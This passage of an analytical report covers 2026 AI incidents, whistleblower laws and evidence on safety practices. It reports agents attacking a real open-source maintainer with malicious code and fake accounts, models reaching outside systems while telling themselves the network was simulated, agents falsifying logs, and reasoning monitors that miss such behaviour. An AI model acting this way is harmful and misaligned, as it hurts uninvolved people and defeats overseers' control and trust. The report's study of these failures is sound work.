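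Some people online focused more on his money than on his argument. They suggested that anyone who leaves OpenAI or a similar company on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they own and how much they have sold. That would be useful to know but hard to interpret, because wealth makes it easier to resign, while someone who still owns shares loses money if the criticism hurts the company. A critic's finances don't affect whether trial and error is a safe way to build these systems.

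### Jacob Coxon and Anthropic

CBS News's page about OpenAI's dismissals featured a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" who had repeated a warning about AI in testimony. The whistleblower was almost certainly Jacob Coxon, who had testified to the New York City Council four days earlier. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, also called Coxon a whistleblower, along with Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI.

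Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. In September 2026, he announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X, which attracted more than 100 million views within days, according to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026). The colleague's response suggests that at least one person at Anthropic thought it was safe to voice this concern publicly.

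At the council hearing on 5 October, Coxon said that AI companies "move fast, break things, fix them later", an approach he said works for a photo-sharing app but not for a technology this powerful. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. His criticism of the companies' working methods is similar to Robinson's, but his forecast is much bleaker.

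"Whistleblower" usually means someone who reveals wrongdoing that an organisation has kept hidden. The best-known parts of Coxon's warning instead concern the direction of the whole industry and did not depend on secret documents. The two OpenAI employees who wrote about monitoring made a narrower complaint that executives could have acted on within weeks, for example by extending a tool the company already had. These differences matter legally because whistleblowing laws often cover only certain kinds of disclosure.

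Within days of the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. He wrote that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that a slowdown was needed. At the hearing, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team that tests its most advanced models for dangers, said that the company welcomed "smart regulation" and that getting AI wrong would have real consequences.

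The timing suggests that Coxon helped make the subject urgent, but not that he changed Amodei's mind. The industry had already had a series of incidents involving AI agents that summer. It is also easier for a chief executive to endorse an industry-wide slowdown than to stop a particular project while competitors continue. Izaguirre noted that a coordinated slowdown faced several obstacles.

Politicians also responded quickly. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," one House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The News International reported that three senators who had disagreed sharply on AI backed the same bill. But President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", and in late September he signed an agreement of voluntary steps with the companies that largely left them to police themselves. At the time of the hearing,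 Izaguirre still described Congress as inactive. New York's council was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law.

Employees who resign and speak out can attract enormous attention without giving anyone new power to stop an AI agent. They also leave the place where warnings first appear. Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind, and both went to METR, where researchers can examine the work of several AI companies. Outside evaluators do not have to fear a manager who wants to meet a launch date, but METR still depends on the companies for access and on their employees feeling free to answer its questions.

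## The UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026

In July 2026 an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI is a government body that measures what advanced AI models can do. Unlike OpenAI, whose executives reportedly put launch dates ahead of better monitoring, it has no product to release, so the incident suggests that such failures can happen without pressure to ship.

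The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. AISI had given it a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and without cyber safeguards. The agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

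The test compared an existing simulated network with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a summary published on 4 August, most runs went as intended:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

### From the first action to the halt

The unsanctioned actions began on Saturday 25 July. AISI noticed them on the morning of Tuesday 28 July, when its security team received an alert that data was leaving a test system through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models.

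The alert came from general security monitoring. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran, so an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued longer. AISI's summary does not establish whether anyone was on duty over the weekend.

Once AISI noticed the problem, it reacted much faster than OpenAI, which had taken hours to begin stopping runs on 19 July. It may have helped that AISI had no launch to protect. But its decision was also easier, because the alert arrived on a weekday morning and staff quickly found proof that the agent was targeting a stranger. The summary does not specify who ordered the halt or whether that person needed permission.

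The maintainer had to deal with the attack without knowing that a government test was behind it. By 4 August AISI had told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. The summary gives no date for the message to the maintainer. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

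### Who approved the test conditions

AISI had chosen both risky conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time. AISI's summary does not name the person or committee that approved this, or record whether anyone objected.

AISI has explained the decision, which OpenAI has not done for the advice of 27 June. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it wrote that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had also not instructed the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit what they did online, because this had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

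The October investigation gives some idea of what an instruction not to attack would have achieved. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulations starting from the agent's summary of its own work just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and the model went on attacking in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

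A clear prohibition might therefore have prevented most of the attacks, though people usually give such instructions at the start of a task, when the effect could differ. But a prohibition that fails 12% of the time is a poor safeguard when the target is a stranger. Replacing Mythos 5 would not solve the problem either, because six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often attacked even though they answered, when asked separately, that this would harm real people.

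Järviniemi and colleagues investigated the model, not AISI's managers. AISI is also sharing transcripts with METR for an independent review. A review of the transcripts alone would not cover how AISI approved the conditions or why it did not reconsider them.

### What changed before the tests resumed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. It would tighten control of internet access, requiring staff to justify it each time instead of granting it by default. It would also monitor evaluations as they ran and reconsider how it designed the tests. AISI also planned to check that agents could solve each task by the intended route, because a faulty prompt had led some agents to treat that route as impossible.

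By 1 October AISI had made the changes and could resume most evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency. The pause lasted roughly two months, compared with about two days for OpenAI's pause in early July.

AISI also searched its records for similar behaviour it might have missed. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's experience that summer suggests such searches are worth doing but can miss cases.

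### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search overlooked some transcripts, and in August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic might not have found it then if it had not agreed to an outside review.

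Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The four incidents differed from AISI's in how the agents got online and how people found out:

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Deliberate | Accidental, because a partner's test environment was misconfigured |
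| What the agents were told | No limits on conduct online | That they had no internet access |
| Runs affected | 10 | 7 |
| How staff found out | A network security alert | Searches of old transcripts |
| Time taken | About three days | About seven months for the earliest |

One company had built all four of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Someone could have checked for internet access before the first run by trying to open an outside website. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

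Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they could reach was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. It blamed the mistake partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. A fast disclosure is still useful if the company labels its explanation as provisional and corrects it, as Anthropic did.

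The revised explanation also has implications for monitoring. When Anthropic tested new monitors on these incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Evaluators who want to protect outsiders should therefore check where an agent connects and what it sends, whatever reasons it gives.

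Anthropic regularly ran these tests before releasing models, so an upcoming launch may have put time pressure on this one. But a team with plenty of time could also have misconfigured the network.

### Explanations that do not need a deadline

The AISI case shows that failures of this kind can happen even when an organisation is not trying to ship a product. Shipping pressure may still make them more common, but testing that would require comparing many organisations, and most of them do not publish their incidents.

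The best-supported alternative explanation is that earlier, uneventful tests had made AISI confident, because AISI more or less said so itself. Uber's managers had become similarly complacent before the Tempe crash. AISI also faced the problem that a clean record with one model is weak evidence about the next. The five other models completed 44 runs without an unsanctioned action, but Mythos 5 took such actions in about one run in five.

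A small trial of each new model would have been more informative. If each run had independently carried the same risk as the 43 Mythos 5 runs, ten closely watched runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem. The true chance may be lower, because some agents reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind. Even so, a trial would have taken little effort and helped AISI check whether its old judgement still held.

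AISI also had recent reasons to reconsider. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action in its test, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, and four days was too short to build a monitoring system, but it was long enough to postpone the test or restrict its internet access.

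AISI's wish for realistic measurements also explains part of what happened. A real attacker can use the internet and may find a way around a model's safeguards, so a test without these advantages can make a dangerous model look safe, and a government that relied on the result might prepare too little. This is a strong argument for switching the safeguards off in a secure environment.

It is a weaker argument for unrestricted internet access. AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools, but it could have allowed this through a list of approved sites. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to build the missing safeguard, just as Knight Capital knew how to build an automatic cut-off.

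There is little evidence that AISI had too few people. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has recruited leading technical staff, although it pays less than private companies. AISI does not say in its summary how many people ran the test, nor does it blame a shortage of staff. A small team might explain why nobody watched the runs over a weekend, but this is a guess.

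AISI had relevant expertise. On 23 July, two days before the first unsanctioned action, it published early lessons from a team that tests the systems AI companies use to monitor their own agents. That team could presumably have told colleagues what might go unnoticed in an unmonitored evaluation. If nobody asked, AISI's problem was closer to one that Vaughan found at NASA, where knowledge stayed inside separate groups.

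### Whether developers' release dates put pressure on AISI

A defender of the shipping-pressure explanation could reply that AISI works to other people's deadlines, because much of its value comes from testing models before developers release them. AISI also has no legal power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so it depends on developers' goodwill. Developers might not invite it back if it is slow or asks for too much.

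AISI's access to new models proved fragile that autumn. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly set to withhold them from the institute. Anthropic had declined to submit a new model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with AISI before release, but it reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The dispute came after the July test, so it cannot have caused the failure, and none of these reports attributes the dispute to the incident.

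The reply is plausible for AISI's work in general, but the evidence for it here is weak. The July test compared two simulated networks using seven models, at least one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers. AISI's summary mentions no release date. The institute also accepted a pause of about two months in its riskiest tests, which would have been hard to justify if developers' timetables had determined its decisions.

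Developers may still have influenced the test conditions indirectly. They let AISI switch off their safeguards because they regarded it as a trusted partner, and AISI wanted to show them and the government how capable the models were. That gave AISI a reason to make its tests demanding, but no reason to leave them unmonitored. AISI's planning records could show whether a deadline played a part, if they include when staff last reviewed internet access, who approved it and what date they were working towards.

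## Laws on whistleblowing, incident reports and stopping AI systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI largely chose for themselves what to publish about the incidents of 2026. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have begun to require some incident reports and to protect some employees who speak up, but they have done much less to decide who may stop an AI agent.

| Law | State in December 2026 | Protection for employees who speak | Incident reports | Means of stopping a system |
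|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Some safety staff | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No requirement |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | None | Within 72 hours | No requirement |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, not passed | Would cover reports of AI dangers | No requirement | No requirement |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force, with high-risk duties postponed | Reports of breaches of the Act | For serious incidents | Required for high-risk systems |

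### Whom California's SB 53 protects

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 calculations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large frontier developers and have extra duties. In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

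The Act's main protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher would normally qualify. An engineer on another team who saw agents using a message board might not, and a contractor would not. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel for employees but criticised the Act for leaving out contractors, consultants and outside auditors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators had narrowed the protection with late amendments.

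An employee who discloses information must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

To be protected, the employee must also tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague who also has safety duties and the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about monitoring probably chose suitable recipients. Whether the Act protected them would also depend on their jobs, when they wrote, and whether they could reasonably connect the gap in monitoring to a breach of the Act or to harm on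 that scale.

An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A judge can also order temporary relief before the trial, and when deciding whether to do so must consider whether the punishment is deterring other employees from speaking up.

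The Institute for Law & AI puts the penalty for retaliation at $10,000. That is trivial for a company whose employees may own shares worth millions, so the burden of proof and the possibility of recovering legal fees probably matter more.

Large developers must also run an internal channel where these employees can report anonymously. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director the report accuses. This schedule would suit reports of a lasting weakness, such as tests that nobody monitors, but it is far too slow when an agent is already attacking someone.

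### Incident reports under SB 53

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
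- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for a missed report. The penalties apply only to large developers and are at most $1 million per violation. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of them each year, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' disclosures. Until then, outsiders have little way of knowing how often anyone files a report or makes a disclosure under the Act.

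### What California did about the OpenAI incident

California did not treat the Hugging Face break-in as reportable. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

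Snow was right about the first three kinds of incident, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The fourth kind is more debatable. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and evade its controls, whereas ExploitGym tests whether a model can hack the targets it has been given. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it states that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running.

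Mission Local also reported that some agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. To treat the break-in as a critical safety incident, the Attorney General would need to show that the falsification deceived OpenAI and demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Act gives no method for measuring that increase. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings, though his office later defended the law's narrow scope to Mission Local.

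The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. The heading of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The unfair competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other laws, so the case could still involve SB 53.

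Bonta blames the break-in on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs and obstructed his investigation. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, and the incidents counted could differ widely in seriousness.

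The lawsuit may affect OpenAI more than a fine under SB 53 would. Bonta is asking for an injunction and for abatement, meaning an order to remove the danger. If he wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it runs and supervises its tests.

California appears not to have publicly penalised anyone under SB 53 by early December 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls the law a critical first step but argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. After the break-in, OpenAI said that the rules should go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026).

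California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state has also adopted standards for independent audits of AI (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Congress could override some of these measures. *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (Newsweek, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. As of December, nobody had formally introduced it.

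### New York's faster deadline and the federal bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended Act still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with the usual 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

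A three-day reporting deadline gives officials a better chance of warning other companies while agents are still active, but it does not help if an incident falls outside the legal definition. According to IRMI, New York asks for much the same information as California, including the date, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. Officials could not tell from these items who noticed the problem first, or why that person did not stop it.

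Legislators dropped whistleblower protection from the final RAISE Act (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). New York will therefore require companies to report but give no new protection to employees who think a report is false or missing. Those employees would have to rely on the state's general employment law.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It would let people report AI dangers to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers without losing their jobs (LegisLetter, *S. 1792*). Those who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and sue in federal court if the department did not act. They could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights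 (Congress.wiki, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

The federal bill would provide much stronger remedies than SB 53, and its protection would not depend on whether an employee's job involved critical safety incidents. However, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that it could leave out evaluators hired to test companies' models and employees who report breaches of state AI laws. An OpenAI employee who believed the company had missed a deadline under SB 53 and reported it might therefore not be protected by the bill.

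The bill was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring that someone have the power to stop an AI system. Under Article 14, companies that build high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can intervene or halt them safely, with a "stop" button or something similar. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If an organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use of the system and inform the company that built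 it and the authorities without undue delay.

These two articles cover more of what is involved in stopping an AI system than any of the American laws do. They require the means to stop a system and some authority to do so, and they specify when the organisation must decide to suspend it. But the duties fall on companies, and regulators enforce them. Neither article protects the person who stops a system from being punished by their employer if the stop turns out to be unnecessary.

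The duties also do not apply until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and border control, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to these dates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the duties would not cover many of the agents in the cases above, because a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

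Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, a much wider group than SB 53 covers. They can report within their organisation or go straight to a public authority. If they go public, the Directive protects them only in certain circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

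### Example: an employee tells a private evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher at a large AI company in California finds logs suggesting that an agent has been evading the company's monitoring. The researcher sends the logs to a private non-profit that evaluates AI models, not to a regulator. The company dismisses the researcher for sharing confidential information.

The researcher would probably be a covered employee under SB 53, and the logs might give reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic risk. But the Act would not protect this disclosure, however serious its contents, because a private evaluator is not among the recipients it covers. The Act also would not stop the company from using a confidentiality agreement to forbid such sharing, because it bans only agreements that block protected disclosures.

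California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job. It protects disclosures to government agencies, the police and certain people in charge at the employer (CalCPA, 2024), provided the employee reasonably believes that the information shows a breach of the law. Disclosures to a private evaluator would not normally be protected under this law either.

The result could change if the researcher had also sent the logs to a manager or the Attorney General. If that report contributed to the dismissal, SB 53 could protect the researcher even though the message to the evaluator was unprotected. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed the researcher for the message to the evaluator alone. Under the general law, if an employee loses their job within 90 days of certain protected acts, this is presumed to be retaliation, but the employer can try to rebut the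 presumption.

The other measures offer the researcher little more protection. The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection, and the federal bill is not law. Even if it were, it would not cover the researcher's message, which went to someone other than Congress, the Justice Department or a manager.

In the EU, the researcher would first need reasonable grounds to believe that the logs revealed a breach covered by the Directive. A private message to an evaluator is not a report to a public authority, and it is usually not a public disclosure. But the Directive allows a company to have an outside organisation run its internal reporting channel. If the company had appointed the evaluator to do this, the message could be a protected internal report.

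The researcher may also have had permission to share the logs, for instance because their job involved working with the evaluator. Permission would help against an accusation of breaking company policy, but it depends on contracts and internal rules and is separate from whistleblower protection. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal.

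This example does not settle any real dispute, including the one over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. The facts of that case are contested, and small differences in what someone sent, to whom and with whose approval could change the answer.

Legislators had some reason to exclude private evaluators. Anybody can call themselves an evaluator, and the logs might contain trade secrets or details that would help a criminal break into computers. But government agencies often lack the expertise to understand such logs, while the evaluators who have it cannot safely receive them. As a compromise, the law could protect disclosures to state-approved auditors if they keep the information confidential. California's new standards for independent audits might be a starting point.

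### Should an employee have a legal right to halt a system?

Most of these rules either protect people who speak up or require companies to report incidents afterwards. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled. But that duty would also have fallen on the company, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the bill would have given employees no right to shut a model down. The SEC's market access rule similarly required brokers to have controls but not to name a person who could disconnect a system.

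A 1989 EU directive on health and safety at work comes close to such a right. If workers or other people are in serious and imminent danger, and a worker cannot reach their immediate superior, the employer must ensure the worker can take appropriate steps to avoid the consequences. The employer may not penalise the worker for those steps unless the worker was careless or negligent. The directive's drafters were thinking of factories and building sites, and it is uncertain how a court would apply it to an AI agent attacking a company in another country.

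A legal right to halt an AI agent would matter most when managers are asleep or want to meet a launch date. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report most critical incidents, but OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the hours after an alert one Sunday morning. A legal right would also be harder to take away than one in company policy, which a new manager can quietly rewrite. And it would reduce the blame for a needless halt. Fear of that blame kept the responder in the earlier illustration from acting.

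The main argument against it is the cost of false alarms. The earlier illustration used invented costs of $200,000 for a needless halt and $50 million for a disaster. At those costs, if 100 employees have the right and each halts something needlessly once a year, the company loses $20 million a year, and the right would have to prevent a disaster every two and a half years to pay for itself. If only ten on-call responders have it, needless halts cost $2 million a year, and preventing one disaster every 25 years is enough. The smaller group might miss problems that other people would have noticed, but those people could still raise the alarm with a responder.

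Stopping a system can also be dangerous. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. An employee could also misuse the right to stop a system in a dispute with a manager, and courts would find it hard to tell a sincere mistake from sabotage.

A legal right to halt an AI agent might hurt the people who hold it. Uber's test-car operator had full authority to brake, and she alone faced criminal charges after the crash in Tempe. If the law names a responder who may halt an agent, the company can more easily blame that person for not doing so. The right also would not help anyone who fails to recognise the danger. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop.

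A narrow right to pause an AI system still seems worthwhile. It could belong to a few trained responders, allow only a short pause before managers decide what to do next, and protect anyone who acted honestly and with reasonable care. Where an abrupt stop would be dangerous, the company could prepare a safe way to pause.

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they respond to critical safety incidents. Legislators could amend it to require that developers name in the framework the roles with authority to stop an AI system, and promise not to punish reasonable use of that authority. A large developer that broke the promise could then face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework.

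## Measured effects of incident reviews, checklists and stop cords

A right to pause an AI agent does little good if people seldom use it. Individual cases cannot show how often people would use it, because investigators and journalists write about halts that came too late, and almost nobody records those that came in time. Hospitals, armies and car factories have used reviews, checklists and stop devices for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results, though far more carefully for some practices than for others.

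### Incident reviews

The debrief, which the US Army calls an after-action review, is the practice closest to the postmortem whose effects have been well measured. People who have just finished a task discuss what happened and what they will do differently next time. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 teams and individuals. It included only studies in which participants took an active part, discussed specific events, had more than one source of information and met to learn rather than to judge anyone. The average session lasted 18 minutes.

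Debriefs improved performance by d = 0.67. Here, d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but *Effective debriefings in the clinical setting* warns against applying the rule rigidly.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their result as a 25% improvement. Their percentages match a conversion from d to percentiles. If results follow a bell curve, an average team that debriefs will do better than about 75% of teams that do not, instead of 50%. This is a gain of 25 percentile points, not a 25% reduction in mistakes. If teams score 60 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, a d of 0.67 would raise the average to about 64, an increase of only 7%.

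The result is fairly robust. Three studies had extremely large effects, but without them d was still 0.54. The effect was smaller in studies with objective measures (0.58) than in studies that relied on ratings (1.07). However, many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random, and 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations rather than real work.

Keiser and Arthur (2021) later combined 61 studies and found a somewhat larger average effect, d = 0.79. The Australian Catholic University (ACU) rated the review's quality as fairly low because it did not analyse how much the findings varied between studies and its checks for publication bias gave mixed results. The two reviews presumably share many earlier studies, so the second provides only partly independent evidence.

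Most of these studies measured how well people did a similar task soon after the discussion. For example, a flight crew in a simulator makes a mistake, talks about it and tries again within hours. But a company that reviews a serious agent incident may not have another for years. The next incident may be quite different, and some of the people who learned from the first will have left by then.

Rare disasters are also hard to study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has one serious agent incident every five years and that good reviews halve this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow roughly 100 companies for five years, half with good reviews and half without. Nobody has run a trial like that. *“A debriefer must be neutral” and other debriefing myths* cites research that links debriefing in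 hospitals with fewer adverse events, but this may be because well-run hospitals debrief more.

The meta-analysis also does not show whether postmortems should be blameless. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's definition of a review excluded punitive ones, so they could not compare the two kinds. They cite research on performance appraisals in which people who expected punishment became more defensive and shared less. That research supports the reasoning behind Google's and Etsy's postmortems but did not measure the postmortems themselves.

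### Surgical checklists

Checklists have better evidence on serious harm, because surgical deaths are common enough to count. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item list at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Staff went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. For example, they confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and told each other what might go wrong.

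After hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Health authorities around the world adopted the checklist, and Ontario required its hospitals to use one. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 Ontario hospitals and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

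Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design at two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another in random order. This let the researchers separate the checklist's effect from changes that were happening anyway.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Eight hospitals in eight countries | 101 hospitals in Ontario | Two hospitals in Norway |
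| Design | Before and after | Before and after | Random order of adoption |
| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 | 4,475 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

One explanation for Ontario's result is ritual compliance, in which staff tick the boxes without having the conversations. Ticking a box takes a second, while a proper check requires the surgeon to stop and listen. The province made hospitals publish how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the study that staff had probably not really been using it.

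Leape may well be right, but Urbach and colleagues had no observers in the operating rooms to confirm it. Also, if supporters blamed every disappointing result on improper use, no result could count against the checklist.

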